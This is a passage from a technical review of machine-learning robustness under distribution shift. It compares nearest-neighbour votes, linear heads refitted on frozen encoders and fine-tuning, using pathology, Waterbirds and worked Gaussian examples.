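| UNI2-h | 0.986 | 0.986 | 0.515 | 13% |
| UNI | 0.982 | 0.999 | 0.108 | 10% |
| Phikon | 0.955 | 1.000 | 0.009 | 17% |

Virchow2 and UNI classify tissue almost equally well by k-NN vote, but one has an index of 0.81 and the other 0.11. Their vote accuracies are similar because nearly all of the 11 neighbours are SS, and the first SO or OS neighbour typically appears at about rank 149. DINOv2, which isn't a pathology encoder, has a higher index than 12 of the 20 that are, although its class accuracy is lower than all of theirs.

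The makeup of the neighbourhoods also correlates with the robustness of trained heads. Grisi and colleagues fitted linear heads on data in which class and centre coincided more and more closely. They ranked the encoders by a related distance-based index and by how much performance the heads retained. The rank correlation across the three benchmarks was between 0.88 and 0.93 when the test patches came from centres seen in training, and between 0.64 and 0.85 for new centres. The k-NN accuracies show that the class information was available from the start, but on encoders with centre-dominated neighbourhoods, the centre was easier for the heads to learn.

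### Restricting the candidates

The simplest remedy is to exclude neighbours that are close for a trivial reason, such as patches from the same slide. A stricter option is to exclude the query's whole domain, so that every neighbour comes from a different one. If there are only two domains and the queries are target images, this is the same as the source test.

The PathoROB index doesn't go that far. SS neighbours still take up places among the k nearest, and the formula then discards them. As a result, between 54% and 90% of the Camelyon patches have no SO or OS neighbour to count, and the patches that do count differ from one encoder to the next. Grisi and colleagues avoid this by searching outwards until they have the five nearest SO and the five nearest OS images. With d_SO and d_OS as the mean cosine distances to these, the score of an image is

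(d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

A related distance-based measure gives every patch a score, which is positive when images of the same class from other centres are closer. The median score ranged from −0.44 to 0.20 across the 20 encoders and was positive for 13 of them. Even under Virchow2, which tied for the best median, 13% of patches scored zero or less. Zero isn't quite neutral if there are more centres than classes, because the larger pool of same-class images from other centres tends to contain closer matches.

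All of this requires someone to have recorded the domain. Excluding images from a patch's own hospital still leaves those from other hospitals that share its scanner, and the centre label doesn't separate stain, scanner and other differences between centres.

Matching instead takes candidates only from the query's own domain, as Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues did when they compared radiographs within one site and view. All the candidates share a domain, so domain can't favour either class. Matching requires labelled images in every domain, and it doesn't show whether images of the same class are close together across domains.

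If the target data have no labels, applying the shift to labelled source images may produce matched references. Robust-GCD does something similar by estimating the corruption from the unlabelled images, applying it to labelled ones, and training on the copies. On the noisy CIFAR-100 images, Wang found that the labelled copies raised accuracy from 2.6% to 61.0% for classes with labels. For the other classes, which had no copies, accuracy fell from 8.2% to zero, apparently because their noisy images were now grouped with noisy examples of the wrong class. Making further copies from images with provisional labels raised accuracy for these classes to 36.8%.

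The copies have to imitate the noise closely. With both kinds of copy, the correct noise gave 58.5% on the noisy images of labelled classes, while the same noise at its weakest level gave 2.3% and blur gave 0%. These results come from training on the copies, so a plain nearest-neighbour search among them with a frozen encoder might do better or worse.

### Choosing the support set in training

An earlier method made the choice of candidates part of training the encoder. Wang, Nguyen and Sabuncu (2023), in *Learning Invariant Representations with a Nonparametric Nadaraya-Watson Head*, replaced the linear head with a weighted vote over a "support set" of labelled images x_i:

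p(y | x) = Σ_{i: y_i = y} exp(−‖f(x) − f(x_i)‖) / Σ_j exp(−‖f(x) − f(x_j)‖)

It resembles a k-NN vote that includes every support image and gives closer ones more weight. With one tumour patch at distance 1 and one normal patch at distance 3, the weights are 0.368 and 0.050, so "tumour" gets 88% of the vote.

During training, Wang and colleagues drew each support set from a single environment, such as one hospital, with equally many images per class. All the candidates then share the hospital's stain, so the encoder has to use something other than stain to separate tumour patches from normal ones and get the vote right. The researchers tested the encoder on environments absent from training. They measured accuracy in finding tumours (Camelyon-17), F1 in finding melanomas (ISIC) and accuracy in the worst region on satellite images (FMoW), all as percentages. F1 penalises both misses and false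 alarms.

| | Tumours | Melanomas | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.3 | 58.2 | 32.6 |
| Weighted vote, mixed support sets in training | 72.0 | 61.9 | 31.6 |
| Weighted vote, one environment at a time in training | 80.0 | 69.6 | 35.0 |
| Linear probe on the encoder from the row above | 75.3 | 61.4 | 33.9 |

Training on one environment at a time scored 3 to 8 points higher than using mixed support sets. It roughly matched the best competing method on tumours and beat it on melanomas, but did worse than it on satellite images, where the competing method reached 40.1%.

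The last row of the table directly compares a linear head with the vote on the same frozen encoder, using the same training data. The linear head did worse under shift in all three tasks. The gap on tumours is smaller than the variation between runs, but the gap on melanomas is 8 points, well above that variation. The comparison is biased towards the vote because the encoder was trained with it.

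With a frozen encoder, choosing the support set at test time is probably not enough. For the encoder trained with mixed support sets, Wang and colleagues took a separate vote in each training environment and averaged the results. Compared with a single vote over all of them together, this changed the scores by −0.1, +2.0 and +0.6 points. Most of the benefit came from changing the encoder, which requires an environment label for every training image.

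*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) applies the same principle to existing encoders. Its method, SPECTRA, trains small add-on modules with less than 5% as many weights as the encoder. The training images show the same tissue under many combinations of stain and scanner. Given a patch, the encoder must pick out the same spot among 900 patches that all share a different combination, so stain and scanner again don't help it find the match.

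The PathoROB index, averaged over its three datasets, rose for all seven pathology encoders. Phikon-v2 gained the most, from 0.470 to 0.836, and Virchow2 the least, from 0.861 to 0.909. The team used the same index to decide when to stop training, so some of the gain may reflect selection. All seven encoders also improved on a separate set of 38 tissue classification tasks. However, on PathoROB's TCGA dataset, the share of neighbours with the right class fell by between 0.010 and 0.030 for every encoder.

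## How a head can fail while neighbours stay right

In the tests by Wang, Nguyen and Sabuncu, a vote among labelled images scored higher under shift than a linear head on the same embeddings. An invented example with two numbers per image shows how this can happen.

### A worked example

The label y is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and the two are equally common. The background sign s is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The embedding of an image is (u, v), where

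u = y + noise

v = 3s + noise

The noise in each is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.7. In the source data, s matches y in 95% of images, so most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. In the target data, s is independent of y. Images of a cow on sand or a camel on grass are called "conflicting", and they make up 5% of the source data and half of the target data.

The shift doesn't change u, so a rule that predicts "cow" whenever u is above zero would be right with probability Φ(1/0.7), or 92%, in both datasets, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t.

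A least-squares head chooses the weights a and b that minimise the average of (y − au − bv)² on the source data. The averages it needs are E[u²] = 1.49, E[v²] = 9.49, E[uv] = 2.7, E[uy] = 1 and E[vy] = 2.7. The best weights solve

1.49a + 2.7b = 1

2.7a + 9.49b = 2.7

which gives a = 0.321 and b = 0.193. A cow on sand then has an average score of 0.321 − 3 × 0.193 = −0.258, with a standard deviation of 0.7 × √(a² + b²) = 0.262. The head labels it "cow" only if the score is positive, which has probability Φ(−0.98), or 16%.

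Now suppose each image is labelled by a majority vote of its neighbours, and there are so many source images that even a tiny neighbourhood around any point contains plenty of them. Around a cow on sand, every neighbour has v close to −3, so v doesn't help distinguish cows from camels. Camels outnumber cows on sand by 19 to 1, and a given value of u is exp(2u/0.49) times as likely for a cow as for a camel. Cows therefore win the vote if exp(2u/0.49) is above 19, which means u is above 0.72. For a cow, the probability of this is Φ((1 − 0.72)/0.7), or 65%.

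When the neighbours come from target data, cows and camels are equally common on sand, so the threshold on u falls to zero and the vote is right 92% of the time. A least-squares head refitted on target data is also right 92% of the time, because E[uv] and E[vy] are now zero, which makes b zero. The case of a camel on grass is symmetric.

| Accuracy on | Matching images | Conflicting images | All source data | All target data |
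|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source head | 99.97% | 16% | 96% | 58% |
| Ideal vote, source neighbours | 99% | 65% | 98% | 82% |
| Ideal vote, target neighbours, or refitted head | 92% | 92% | 92% | 92% |

The embedding is the same in every row. The refitted head is also the worst of the three on source data, because the background is useful there.

### Local votes and global boundaries

The source head predicts "cow" when u is above −0.60v. On sand, at v = −3, the threshold is 1.80, so the head misclassifies a cow with the average u of 1. The local vote's threshold there is 0.72, so it labels that cow correctly.

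The straight boundary u = −0.24v, which passes through the local thresholds on both sand and grass, gets 65% of conflicting images right, compared with 16% for the line fitted by squared error. Logistic regression, a more common way to fit a classifier head, would end up close to the better line, because images that already score well on the correct side barely affect its loss. Most of the gap therefore comes from the squared error.

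The shape of the boundary matters more when the shortcut is stronger. Suppose the target images have brighter sand, with v around −6. The better line now requires u above 1.44, and its accuracy on cows on sand falls to 27%. The ideal local vote stays at 65%, because brighter sand doesn't change the 19 to 1 ratio. A linear head keeps increasing the effect of the background as the sand gets brighter, even though that effect levels off in the source data.

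How long the head is trained also matters. If gradient descent starts from zero weights, its first step points along (1, 2.7) for both squared error and logistic loss. A head with those weights gets almost no conflicting images right. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) proves a related result for neural networks. Early in training, a shortcut with a much lower noise-to-signal ratio than the real feature almost entirely determines the output, even if the real feature predicts the class better. In the cow example, the ratios are 0.23 for the background and 0.7 for the animal.

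Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, analyse the same kind of Gaussian model and derive the error of every linear head on matching and conflicting images. They prove that the highest accuracy a linear head can reach on the worse of these two groups is the accuracy of the real feature alone, and that a head reaches it only by putting zero weight on the shortcut. That accuracy is 92% with the numbers used here, so the refitted head is the best linear head as measured by accuracy on the worse group.

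They also show that a shortcut-driven classifier makes most of its errors on conflicting images. Their example is Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds in which the background matches the bird in about 95% of training images. A classifier that follows the background 98% of the time would make 72% of its errors on conflicting images. For the least-squares head in the cow example, the share is 99%.

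Measurements on Waterbirds show the same ordering as the example, with much smaller gaps. *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports accuracy on the worst-classified combination of bird and background after training on the whole dataset. Ordinary training reached 84.2% and a single nearest neighbour reached 90.0%. A method trained with labels for these combinations reached 92.4%.

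### How a large k outvotes the rare group

The ideal vote assumes unlimited source images. With 1,000, there are 475 cows on grass, 475 camels on sand, 25 cows on sand and 25 camels on grass. A typical cow on sand, at (1, −3), is two units from the centre of the camels on sand. At that distance, the camels' density is 1.7% of its peak, so the 475 camels add as much density as about eight images centred on the cow's position would. The 25 cows on sand are centred there, so roughly 76% of the very nearest neighbours are cows.

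As the neighbourhood widens, it takes in camels faster than cows. A circle of radius 0.7 contains about ten cows and seven camels on average. At a radius of 0.84 there are between 12 and 13 of each, so the vote is tied at about k = 25. Once k is above 50, the 25 cows on sand can't form a majority even if all of them are included. The cows on grass don't change this, because they are six units away and nearly all the camels on sand are closer. At k = 500 the neighbourhood covers roughly everything on sand, 5% of which is cows.

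With 100,000 source images in the same proportions, the tie comes at about k = 2,500, so the usual k = 20 is safe. Cows and camels are already equally common, so balancing the classes doesn't help. The imbalance is between cows on sand and camels on sand, and correcting it requires background labels.

The scale of v also affects the value of k at which the tie occurs. If v is multiplied by ten, the least-squares head divides b by ten and makes the same predictions, but the nearest neighbours change because distance now depends almost entirely on the background. A circle wide enough to hold a few images on similar sand also reaches most of the way from the cows to the camels. With 1,000 source images, the tie then occurs at about k = 3 instead of 25.

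### When the source has no similar images

Source neighbours can fail as badly as the head. Without the 50 conflicting source images, every source cow stands on grass and every source camel on sand. The source images closest to a cow on sand are then camels, because the source camels' centre is two units away and the source cows' centre is six. The source head and the ideal source vote now share the boundary u = −3v, and each gets about 0.02% of conflicting images right.

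Target neighbours are still right 92% of the time, so the embedding separates the classes well. A researcher who measured only agreement with source neighbours would wrongly conclude that the encoder can't tell cows from camels on sand.

Using the source labels more cleverly would not reliably fix this. The source data contain no images in which the animal and background conflict, so the labels could mean either "cow or camel" or "grass or sand". The second reading fits slightly better because the background feature v is less noisy relative to its size.

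### Guarantees without shift

The classic result on nearest neighbours is from Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*. Let R* be the Bayes error, which is the lowest error any classifier could achieve from the same inputs. For two classes, the error R of a single nearest neighbour, in the limit of infinitely many labelled examples, satisfies

R* ≤ R ≤ 2R*(1 − R*)

With enough examples, the nearest neighbour of a point x is almost at x. If the label there is "cow" with probability η(x), then the query's label and its neighbour's label behave like two independent draws with that probability, so they differ with probability 2η(x)(1 − η(x)). Averaging this probability over x gives R, and a standard inequality gives the upper bound.

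Cover and Hart's proof assumed that η and the density of the inputs are continuous almost everywhere. Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, showed that the upper bound holds for every distribution of inputs and labels, as long as the query and the stored examples are drawn independently from that distribution.

Under distribution shift, a source reference set violates that last condition. In the cow example, the Bayes error on target data is 7.7%, so the bound is 14.1%. The limiting error is about 11% with a single target neighbour, which is within the bound, but about 19% with a single source neighbour, and adding more source images will not reduce it.

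There is a second gap between the theorem and its use on images. If the search takes place among embeddings, R* is the lowest error achievable from the embedding, which can be higher than the lowest error achievable from the image. Rimanic, Renggli and colleagues (2020), in *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations*, account for this. For a two-class problem, an encoder f with d-dimensional embeddings and n labelled examples, they bound the expected error of k-NN above the Bayes error of the original images by a sum of three terms, each up to a constant factor:

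1/√k + L(k/n)^(1/d) + ε^(1/4)

- The first term is the noise of a small vote.
- The second grows with the width of the neighbourhood. L measures how steeply the output of a head g can change from one embedding to the next, and for a linear head with a sigmoid output it is proportional to the length of the weight vector.
- The third measures lost information. ε is the average squared difference between g(f(x)) and the true probability of the label given the image.

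The bound holds for any such head g, so a good head with small weights is evidence that k-NN will work too. If two encoders support equally accurate probability estimates, k-NN should work better on the one whose head has smaller weights. Rimanic and colleagues tested the theory on 30 feature transformations and six datasets of images and text, and found that both information loss and steepness affected k-NN error.

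The bound also assumes a single distribution, but an encoder that preserves all the relevant information on source data can lose some of it on target data. Rimanic and colleagues draw an example in which the encoder outputs only whether a point lies inside a circle. On the source data, one class is inside the circle and the other is outside, so no relevant information is lost. On the target data, parts of both classes lie inside the circle and get the same embedding, so no head or neighbour vote can separate them.

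They do prove a guarantee for small shifts. If the encoder raises the Bayes error by at most δ on source data, it raises it by at most δ + e on target data, provided the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions is no more than e²/(8 ln 2) bits. This condition is very strict, since even allowing ten percentage points of extra error (e = 0.1) requires a divergence below 0.002 bits. The shift in the cow example has a divergence of about 0.71 bits, which requires an e of about 2. Error rates can't exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing in this case, even though the embedding remains just as useful for telling cows from camels.

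### Guarantees under shift

Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, study k-NN on a mixture of source and target examples. They measure the shift by how thinly the source data cover the regions where target data lie. They compare the share of source data within a radius r of a target point with the share of target data there. The "transfer exponent" is γ if the source share can shrink relative to the target share as fast as r^γ, but no faster. It is zero if the source is nowhere thinner than the target by more than a fixed factor, and infinite if some target images lie where the source has no data.

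Their result puts source labels on the same scale as target labels. Up to constant factors, n source examples are worth

n^(d₀ / (d₀ + γ/α))

target examples, where α describes how smoothly the label probability changes and d₀ = 2 + d/α for target data spread fairly evenly over d dimensions. Take d = 10 and α = 1, so that d₀ is 12. A million source images are then worth about a million target images if γ is 0, about 32,000 if γ is 4, and 1,000 if γ is 12. If γ is infinite, they are worth almost nothing. Kpotufe and Martinet also prove that, in the worst case, no other classifier could improve on these rates by more than constant factors, even one that knew exactly how the source and target images are distributed.

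Real shifts may break the assumption that the probability of a label given the input stays the same. If the inputs are embeddings, this has to hold for p(y|z), which can change even when p(y|x) doesn't. In the cow example, the target data are nowhere more than ten times as dense as the source data, so coverage is as good as the theory requires, with γ = 0. But at (1, −3) the probability of "cow" is 76% in the source and 98% in the target. Kpotufe and Martinet note that such a change adds a separate error term to their rates, so more source images wouldn't remove that term.

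Their method for reducing labelling has the same weakness. It requests a label for a target image only if fewer than half of the image's nearest neighbours in the combined data already have one. If the source set is ten times as large as the target set, slightly more than half of the nearest neighbours of a typical image of a cow on sand are labelled source images, so the method would usually not request labels for such images.

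An infinite γ is sometimes too pessimistic, because a few outlying target images can produce one. *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (Zamolodtchikov, 2026) instead measures how thin the source data are, averages this over the target data, and adapts k to each query. This helps when the inputs are unbounded, but the theory concerns numerical predictions, excludes Gaussian data, and again assumes that the relation between input and output is unchanged.

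Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, start from the embedding and allow source and target images to look completely different. They prove that k-NN with source labels alone approaches the lowest possible target error if the encoder meets three conditions:

- The embedding keeps all the information needed to classify source images, and a gap of width ρ separates the classes.
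- Every target image lies close to some source image, at a distance of less than half of ρ.
- Whenever a source image and a target image are less than half of ρ apart, the best label for both is the same.

The number of neighbours must also grow with the source set but shrink as a share of it, which rules out the oversized neighbourhoods described above.

Real embeddings may violate any of these conditions. Classes often overlap, as in the cow example, which leaves no gap. A team can test the first condition with labelled source images, and the second by adding unlabelled target images. The third depends on the target labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if some candidate encoder meets the first two conditions but fails the third, no method can guarantee good target accuracy from labelled source data and unlabelled target data, no matter how much of either is available.

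The source without conflicting images shows why. One encoder could keep only u and another only v, and both would classify the source data well and place target images among source images. Labelling target images by their source neighbours would be right 92% of the time with the first encoder and 50% with the second, but the unlabelled data can't be used to tell which encoder is which. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest labelling a small target sample and keeping the encoder whose source neighbours classify it best. With 20 labelled target images, the first encoder would get about 18 right and the second about 10.

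## Refitting the head on a frozen encoder

Labelled target images can do more than help a team choose between encoders. The team can also fit a new head with them. In the cow example, the source head was right on 58% of target images and a refitted head on 92%, although both used the same embedding. Several papers have built an argument on results like this:

1. The source head does badly on target images.
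2. A new head, fitted with labelled target images on the same frozen encoder, does well on other target images.
3. The new head receives only the embedding, so the embedding must contain information that predicts the class.
4. The source head was therefore at fault, and the encoder was not.

Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, turn this into arithmetic. They split the source head's drop in accuracy into two parts:

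- Head bias is the refitted head's accuracy on target data minus the source head's accuracy on target data.
- Shift sensitivity is the source head's accuracy on source data minus the refitted head's accuracy on target data.

In the cow example, accuracy drops 38 points, from 96% to 58%. Head bias accounts for 34 of those points and shift sensitivity for 4. The 4 points are lost because the background, which helped on source data, can't help on target data. The encoder still represents the animal as well as before, so Shi and colleagues' treatment of shift sensitivity as a property of the encoder isn't quite right here.

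### Encoders trained with a shortcut

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) first trained a network in the ordinary way on the bird pictures of Waterbirds. Its accuracy on the worst-classified combination of bird and background was 73.8%, and rose to 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The same change raised accuracy from 38.4% to 94% for a network that had never seen a bird on the "wrong" background. Both networks had learned to recognise the birds, but the backgrounds were causing them to misclassify some.

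The researchers then discarded the head and fitted a new one on a small set with equally many images of each combination. Accuracy on the worst combination rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. On CelebA, where the task is to detect blond hair and 1% of the pictures show blond men, it rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. A method that trains the whole network with a group label for every training image got 91.4% on the bird images and 88.9% on CelebA. The refit lowered average accuracy on the original mix of images, from 98.1% to 94.2% for the bird images, because the background helps predict the label in that mix.

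These encoders were pretrained on ImageNet and may already have learned features of birds. A further experiment used small networks without pretraining. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 above a second picture, which defined the label. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the source head had 0% accuracy on the worst combination of digit and lower picture. A refitted head still classified the lower picture well if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it showed a car or a truck. When the digit matched the label in 99% or 95% of training images, a refitted head did well on all three kinds of picture.

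Shi and colleagues used similar images, with cars and planes next to the digits. They compared encoders trained with labels, encoders trained to match altered copies of an image, and autoencoders, which learn by compressing and reconstructing images. They also tested coloured shapes, tumour patches from a new hospital, and satellite images. The table gives target accuracy in percent for the source head, then for the refitted head. The source figures are the refitted figures minus the reported head bias.

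| Task | Supervised | Self-supervised | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car or plane, beside a digit | 51 → 52 | 51 → 86 | 51 → 80 |
| Shape, with misleading colour | 33 → 44 | 33 → 83 | 33 → 53 |
| Tumour patches | 79 → 87 | 81 → 90 | 55 → 87 |
| Satellite images, worst region | 29 → 36 | 22 → 30 | 16 → 23 |

With the source head, all three kinds of encoder perform at chance on the first two tasks. Refitting the head shows that the supervised encoder had discarded almost all information about the vehicle, which agrees with what Kirichenko and colleagues found for cars and trucks, while the self-supervised encoders had kept it. The supervised encoders did much better on real images, and the autoencoders' 55% on tumour patches was mostly due to the source head.

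The satellite row is harder to interpret. The supervised encoder's worst-region accuracy was 73% on source data, so the refit recovers only 7 of the 45 points lost. The supervised encoder still beats the others on target data. Their smaller shift sensitivity partly reflects low source accuracy, about 39% for the self-supervised ones. Shi and colleagues fitted the new heads on a tenth of the target test images, which may be too few for 62 classes. A small recovery after refitting can mean that the encoder lacks the needed information or that there were too few labels to fit the head.

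### Several domains, and heads damaged by averaging

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, ran the test on benchmarks that contain the same classes in several styles, such as photographs, clip art and paintings. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on all the domains except one and froze it. Then they fitted a linear head on labelled images from every domain, including the held-out one, and tested it on other images from the held-out domain. They call this "cheating" because the usual rules forbid using any labels from that domain.

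The cheating head beat the best published methods by roughly 10% to 15%. It usually came close to a network trained end to end on all the domains, though on a few domains it was about five points worse. So fine-tuning on the other domains had produced nearly all the features a linear head needed.

They also checked another explanation, that an embedding with thousands of numbers might be so flexible that a linear head can do well on anything. If so, refitting the head should work just as well on the ResNet-50 before fine-tuning, but it didn't reliably do so. This strengthens step 3 for the fine-tuned encoder. It is also a reason to be cautious about applying the conclusion to pretrained encoders in general, because the pretrained encoder failed this test.

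A head can also fail when the images haven't changed. In federated learning, several clients train copies of a network on their own data and a server averages the weights. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2026) studies the case where each client's data comes mostly from a few classes. With ten clients and the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the averaged network reached 43% accuracy. It classified 82% of birds correctly but no cats or deer.

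For every class, the researchers searched the frozen network for a small set of channels that could produce the right answer on their own. These "circuits" correctly classified 99.9% to 100% of the images in their own class, including cats and deer. These scores are weaker evidence than they look because they count only images from the circuit's own class, so a circuit that answered "cat" to every picture would also score 100%.

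The refits are more convincing. Linear probes fitted on the full training set did substantially better than the averaged head, so the frozen features still distinguished the classes. A head refitted on 200 images, 20 per class, restored only part of the lost accuracy. The paper therefore claims that lost features don't fully explain the failure, but not that the features are intact. Most of the experiments used networks with 99.9% of their weights removed, but the pattern also appeared in ordinary dense networks.

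### Whether source labels could have been enough

Showing that the embedding had the information doesn't show that the source head was at fault, because the refitted head used target labels and no source head had any. In the cow example, the source head beats the refitted head on source data, so it did well on the task it was trained for. When a digit matches the label in every training image, nothing in the source data favours using the picture below the digit over the digit itself. Calling the source head "at fault" then means only that it doesn't suit the target data.

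Answering this requires a head that does better on the same embedding without target labels. Such heads exist when the source data contain some conflicting images. One is the vote among source neighbours in the cow example. Kirichenko and colleagues point to another, by Qiu and others (2023), which refits the last layer on withheld training images and gives more weight to those with a high loss. It doesn't need a balanced set, but the withheld images must include some of the rare ones.

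Rosenfeld and colleagues tried to avoid needing target labels by adjusting the embeddings. For example, a feature might have the values 1 and 3 for two classes in one domain, and 10 and 14 in another. Subtracting each domain's mean gives ±1 and ±2, and dividing by each domain's spread gives ±1 in both, so a single head fits both domains. Their method, DARE, does this for the whole embedding by "whitening" it, so that every feature has the same spread and no two are correlated. For a new domain, it uses the average of the training domains' adjustments. Because the new domain's mean is unknown, the head must also give all classes equal scores at each training domain's mean, in the hope that the new mean won't affect predictions either.

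On Office-Home, a set of everyday objects in four styles, DARE beat an ordinary linear head on the same frozen features by 2.9 to 3.4 points in every style. On the six domains of DomainNet, it gained 0.5 to 4.1 points. On two other benchmarks, the changes ranged from −3.6 to +2.4 points. This is progress without target labels, but the gains are much smaller than those of the cheating head, which used them.

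Whitening can increase the errors caused by a shortcut that no longer holds. In the cow example, the least-squares version with the exact target covariance gives weights of 0.374 on the animal and 0.258 on the background, and accuracy on conflicting images falls from 16% to about 10%. DARE assumes that the label depends on the adjusted embedding in the same way in every domain, which is false here because grass is no longer associated with cows.

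### Freezing the encoder or fine-tuning it

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, also worked without target labels, but they varied the encoder. They fitted a linear head on a frozen pretrained encoder and compared it with fine-tuning, in which the encoder and head train together. A third method fitted the head first and then fine-tuned everything. Six source datasets and ten target datasets gave these accuracies in percent:

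| | Source average | Target average | DomainNet targets | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 | 55.5 | 92.3 |
| Linear head, frozen encoder | 82.9 | 66.2 | 79.7 | 82.7 |
| Linear head, then fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 | 80.7 | 93.5 |

Fine-tuning did worse than the frozen encoder on eight of the ten targets. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which closely resemble their source datasets. Fine-tuning could also outperform the frozen encoder when the pretrained encoder was weaker.

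To illustrate the proposed mechanism, suppose the right answer is x₁ + x₂ and the pretrained encoder already outputs exactly that. A perfect head then multiplies the output by 1. Suppose also that x₂ is zero in all the source data.

- With the encoder frozen, the head learns the weight 1 and is right everywhere.
- Fine-tuning starts with a head weight v near 0 and encoder weights B₁ = B₂ = 1. The source data give no reason to change B₂. Both v and B₁ grow until vB₁ = 1.
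- Small gradient steps keep B₁² − v² at its starting value of 1, so training ends near B₁ = 1.27 and v = 0.79. The model now outputs x₁ + 0.79x₂, which is perfect on source data and 21% too low along x₂.
- If fine-tuning starts from v = 1 instead, the error is already zero and nothing moves.

In this example, both the head and the encoder are damaged. If x₁ is zero in all the target data, refitting the head can set v back to 1 and remove the error. If both inputs vary, the encoder outputs 1.27x₁ + x₂, and no value of v can turn that into x₁ + x₂.

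Kumar and colleagues looked for this distortion in a real network by measuring how far fine-tuning moved the embeddings of animal photographs. The average distance was 0.0188 for source images and 0.0167 for target images. In the example, embeddings along x₂ don't move at all, so this small difference is weak evidence that fine-tuning changes source and target embeddings unevenly. The difference between methods is clearer, since fitting the head first cut the distances to 0.0011 and 0.0009.

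These results do not necessarily contradict those of Rosenfeld and colleagues, whose encoder needed fine-tuning before a refit would work. Their refit used target labels, so it measured the class information in the embedding, while Kumar and colleagues measured how well a source head carried over. Fine-tuning can plausibly add class information while making the head less portable. The encoders also differed, since Kumar and colleagues chose ones with good pretrained features, including CLIP and the self-supervised MoCo-v2.

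More recent work with frozen CLIP encoders also finds that fitting to source labels can hurt under shift. *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025) trains small networks called adapters on top of the embedding and blends their output with the original. With too much weight on the adapter, CLIP often did worse than with class names alone, especially on shifted data. DINOv2 was less affected. Since the encoder never changed, the drop in performance came entirely from the adapters.

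### What a refitted head may be using

A linear head on 2,048 features can usually separate 200 images perfectly even when their labels are random. Step 2 of the argument therefore needs separate test images, and refitting the head a second time with shuffled labels is a quick way to check that no test information leaks into training.

Separate test images don't protect against a shortcut that exists only in the target data. Suppose one photographer took nearly all the target camel images at dusk. A head refitted on an embedding that recorded the light and nothing about the animal would be accurate, even on test images from the same collection. Step 3 would still hold, because the embedding does predict the class, but it would be wrong to conclude that the encoder can still tell cows from camels.

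Some of the experiments rule out such shortcuts better than others. Shi and colleagues paired digits and vehicles at random, so no head could use the digit to guess the vehicle. But with their tumour patches, recognising the slide may help a head if patches from one slide fall on both sides of the split. Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted the head on source and target images together, which gives some protection. However, if no source photograph was taken at dusk, a head can still use dusk as a cue without fitting the source photographs any worse.

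Balancing the data, as Kirichenko and colleagues did, removes only the shortcuts that somebody has labelled. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the method to medical images and concluded that it can improve worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. A stronger test would apply the refitted head to a second target collection, from another photographer or hospital, without fitting it again.

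### When the encoder is the bottleneck

A refitted head can't use a feature that the encoder never learned. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, formalized this objection with a small convolutional network and two features, one real and one a shortcut. In one of their settings, the real feature matches the label in 75% of images in every environment. The shortcut matches it in 90% of images in one training environment and 80% in another.

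In a simplified linear version of the network, ordinary training provably learns both features at once but strengthens the shortcut more at every step. This explains why refitting so often works, since the real feature is already in the embedding but has less weight. It also suggests that refitting can fail when the real feature is only weakly tied to the label or hard for the network to learn, because that feature may still be faint when training stops.

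Chen and colleagues also studied IRMv1, a training penalty that favours features for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. They prove that, in their model, the penalty alone doesn't teach the network new features, so the result depends heavily on the features learned in ordinary training beforehand. To remedy this, they repeatedly separate the training images the network classifies correctly from those it misclassifies, then train it to learn from the second group without forgetting the first. They report improvements on coloured digits and on six datasets with real distribution shifts.

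The successful refits still stand, but the objection limits how far they generalise, since an encoder that passes on one shift may fail on another. For example, Kirichenko and colleagues added stylised pictures, which have misleading textures, to the ImageNet training data. Training the whole network on the mixture raised accuracy on corrupted images from 39.8% to 45.7%, while refitting only the head on it gave 40.7%. On drawings and other renditions of the same classes, the two methods scored almost the same, at 27.6% and 27.2%. Neither head was fitted on corrupted images, though, so a refit that used them might have done better.

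*Kernel-Based Steering of CLIP with Vision-Language Model Preferences* (2026) trains a CLIP model to reproduce another model's judgements of how similar pairs of dog pictures are. The paper then scores how highly the trained model ranks pictures of the same breed in a search, using 500 images of breeds absent from training. On a frozen encoder, a linear head improved this score by 13.9 points and a small neural network by 22.8. Small trainable additions inside the encoder, with about as many trained weights as that network, improved it by 38.1.

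The frozen embedding therefore contained much information that the linear head missed, but adapting the encoder still improved results far more. Part of the gap may come from information that earlier layers carry and the last layer drops. The task also differs from the usual refit because these heads output new embeddings for unfamiliar breeds instead of labels for familiar classes.

### Refitted heads compared with neighbours

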